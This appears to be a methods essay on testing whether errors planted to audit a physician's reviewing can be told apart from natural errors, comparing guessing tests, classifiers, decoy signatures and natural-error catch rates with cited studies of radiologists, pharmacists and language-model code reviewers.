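The experts in a guessing test know that there is something to find. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from a radiologists' association, describes a study in which 17 radiologists first viewed a mix of real and AI-generated X-rays without being told that any were artificial. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once they knew, they sorted real from artificial with an average accuracy of 75%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of radiologists and the second is an accuracy rate that would be 50% from guessing alone. Still,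 they suggest that a guessing test will overstate what an unsuspecting reviewer notices. The test could also understate what the physician notices, if months of feedback have taught him signatures that the other experts haven't had a chance to learn.

#### Why not ask the physician himself

The researcher most wants to know which planted answers the audited physician recognizes. But asking him which answers look planted gives him a reason to look for differences between planted and real answers in the next batch.

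Researchers who send actors posing as patients face the same choice. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, the researchers told pharmacists beforehand to telephone if they suspected a visit from an actor, and to give the date, time and drug dispensed. The researchers could then exclude detected visits, but every pharmacist knew to watch for an actor. The study of online consultations in China described earlier did not have this problem, but its detection rate of zero is based only on doctors not reporting any suspicion. The medical researcher could ask the physician after his last batch, when the question can no longer change his work, though the physician might still not admit to gaming the audit.

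### Training a program to tell them apart

A classifier can sort far more errors than a panel of experts can. The researcher would collect several hundred planted and natural errors, train the classifier on some, and test it on the rest. She should give it only what the physician can see, such as the text and its formatting. If an answer has both an original and an altered version, both should go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the classifier could do well on the test by remembering the answer.

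If half of the test items are planted and the program labels a share *a* of all the items correctly, its r − f is 2a − 1. For example, an accuracy of 65% gives 0.30. Apart from sampling error, this value is a lower bound on the total variation distance between planted and natural errors in the features the program uses.

If a classifier can tell planted errors from real ones, the two kinds differ in some way. That difference is a signature if a reviewer can perceive it, but the classifier's success doesn't show that any reviewer uses it. The classifier might rely on planted sentences having 4% more commas, which no physician would notice.

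A classifier's failure to tell planted items from real ones is harder to interpret, because a reviewer may notice differences that the classifier misses. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) describes two ways planted software bugs can look unnatural. Their variable names may be obviously machine-generated, or their data flow may not fit the rest of the code. A simple classifier could learn to spot odd names from a few examples, but spotting odd data flow would require analyzing how the program works. Likewise, a classifier without information about which tablets exist will miss an invented tablet that a physician would notice at once.

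In the X-ray study, neither radiologists nor AI models were consistently better at telling generated images from real ones. On images made with ChatGPT, the best radiologist was right 92% of the time and the best of four AI models 85%. On chest X-rays made with another generator, the best model was right 89% of the time and the best radiologist 78%. RSNA reports that specialists in bones and muscles did better than other radiologists, but years of experience made no difference.

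The nearest published example for planted errors is *WitnessGym* (2026), which used a program to plant bugs in real software. It paired 700 of these with 700 historical bugs from the same projects, with edits of similar size. Two language models judged which bug in each pair was more realistic, and they chose the historical one 51.6% and 52.1% of the time. The study had defined accuracies between 45% and 55% as equivalent to guessing, and the 90% intervals for both models were within that range.

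They also checked whether the models could recognize a signature by adding useless functions and unnatural comments to 100 of the planted bugs. The models then chose correctly 92% and 84.5% of the time. The medical researcher could borrow this step by putting curly quotation marks into some planted answers. If her classifier misses even those, its failure to detect the others is not evidence that they resemble real answers.

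The result is limited partly because the models were poor judges of individual bugs, changing their choice about a third of the time when the researchers swapped the order of a pair. Matching the bugs by size also removed a possible clue to which ones were planted. If the medical researcher's alterations were always shorter than natural errors, a physician could notice, but a test with size-matched errors would not reveal it.

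The judges in *WitnessGym* followed written instructions and were not trained on examples. OpenAI's discriminators, described earlier, were trained on examples, but these were of tampered and untouched code. A search found no study that trained a classifier to separate planted errors from natural ones, so using one for this check is a proposal.

### Putting the signature on correct answers

To test whether the physician relies on a suspected signature, the researcher can add it to answers that a panel has confirmed as correct, without changing the medical content. For example, she changes "twice daily" to "2x a day". She then mixes these decoys into his batch and compares how often he flags them with how often he flags ordinary correct answers.

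She needs the ordinary answers because some reviewers flag a lot of correct work. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tests a system that withholds doubtful answers to questions about databases. The researchers planted errors in correct answers and also rescored the same answers unchanged. The system withheld about a third to two fifths of the unchanged answers, so the share of planted errors it withheld exaggerated how well it detected them. Zubeldia and colleagues also had their AI reviewers read a clean copy of every paper, to see how often the reviewers reported errors nobody had planted.

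Suppose the physician flags 2 of 40 ordinary correct answers and 8 of 40 decoys. He seems to treat "2x a day" as a reason to flag, though the difference could still be due to chance because he flagged so few answers.

If the physician flags both equally often, he may still recognize the signature. He might see "2x a day", reread the answer, correctly decide that nothing is wrong and not flag it. If the software records his reading time, that may show more. In the crowd-work experiment with shoe and clothing reviews, workers with reliable warnings spent longer on the marked questions. Longer times on the decoys would suggest that the physician is looking harder at answers with the signature.

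The researcher can test only signatures she has thought of, perhaps because an expert mentioned them in a guessing test. Some signatures can't be added to a correct answer because they are themselves errors, such as a tablet that doesn't exist or a dose that contradicts another dose.

Unlike a guessing test, decoys test the audited physician during his ordinary work, without asking him anything. They also make the signature less useful for spotting planted errors. If "2x a day" appears in all 20 planted answers and no others, the physician can identify every planted answer by that phrase. If 20 decoys also contain it, only half of the answers with the phrase have a planted error.

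A few searches found no published use of such decoys with human reviewers, so this too is a proposal. The closest study is *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which tested X-ray detection software on harmless objects shaped like prohibited ones. However, those objects imitated a feature of real weapons, not a sign that somebody had planted one.

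### Comparing the catch rate with natural errors

The most direct check is to estimate the working detection rate and compare it with the catch rate. The researcher draws a random sample of real answers that the physician has already reviewed, including ones he passed. A panel of other physicians searches these answers for errors without seeing his verdicts. She then calculates the share of the errors the panel found that he had also flagged.

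Suppose the panel finds 20 real errors in 200 answers, and the reviewer had flagged 9 of them, or 45%. If he caught 17 of 20 planted errors, or 85%, the gap is 40 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 13 to 67. A gap like this is a reason not to trust the catch rate on planted errors, but it doesn't reveal the cause. The reviewer may be recognizing the planted errors, or they may be easier to find.

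In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) compared real and planted bugs using 12 language models that review code for computer chips. Each of 42 designs had one version with a bug that a language model had made while writing the code, and another with a bug that a program had planted by changing a single operation. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted change is one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that a model wrote to look right. If so, the reviewers missed more real bugs because those were harder to find, and they need not have recognized the others as planted.

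The database study found a larger gap. Its system withheld every planted error that fixed rules could check, which covered four kinds, and 70% to 90% of those that needed a language model's judgement. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced on its own. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* recommends reporting detection of real errors alongside detection of planted ones. Both studies tested software, so applying this comparison to physicians is a proposal.

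The researcher should also check that the physician flagged an answer for the right reason. In the chip study, one of the weaker models flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. If the physician marks the words he objects to, the researcher can ask the panel whether he found the same error they did.

#### Errors that nobody found

The panel will miss some errors too, and the physician has probably missed most of the same ones. Suppose the 200 answers contain 30 errors and the panel finds 20. The physician flagged 9 of those 20, but only 1 of the 10 the panel missed. His working detection rate is 10/30, or 33%, but comparing him with the panel gives 9/20, or 45%. If the panel then accepts the extra error he flagged and the researcher adds it to both counts, she gets 10/21, or 48%, which is even further from the true rate.

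Ecologists estimate how many animals live in an area from the overlap between two rounds of trapping, and she could try the same with errors. The physician found 10 errors, the panel found 20, and 9 were on both lists, so the estimated total is 10 × 20/9, or about 22. His detection rate is again 45%. The method assumes that errors the panel missed are no harder for the physician to find than errors it caught, which is unlikely.

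*Auditing Haldane Consistency in Reversible Enzyme Kinetics* (2026) faces the same problem with published enzyme measurements. Nobody knows which real records are wrong, apart from a handful of mistakes that scientists have acknowledged. The researchers therefore planted errors in records that looked consistent, and they present their detection rates as applying only to those errors.

A panel can also report errors that aren't there. In the chip study, a design counted as buggy if it failed a simulation. Mahmud found that six of the 120 designs counted as buggy worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Before they were removed, these six accounted for half of the bugs that the reviewers had "missed". A medical panel that objected to the five-day course of amoxicillin would lower the physician's apparent detection rate in the same way.

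Simulation can expose a bug that no reviewer has noticed. Medicine has no equally general method, but the researcher could find some errors without relying on a reader's attention. For example, a program could compare every dose in the 200 answers with a pharmacy's database, and a physician could confirm the mismatches. The researcher would then have a nearly complete count of wrong doses, though not of bad advice about a potassium test.
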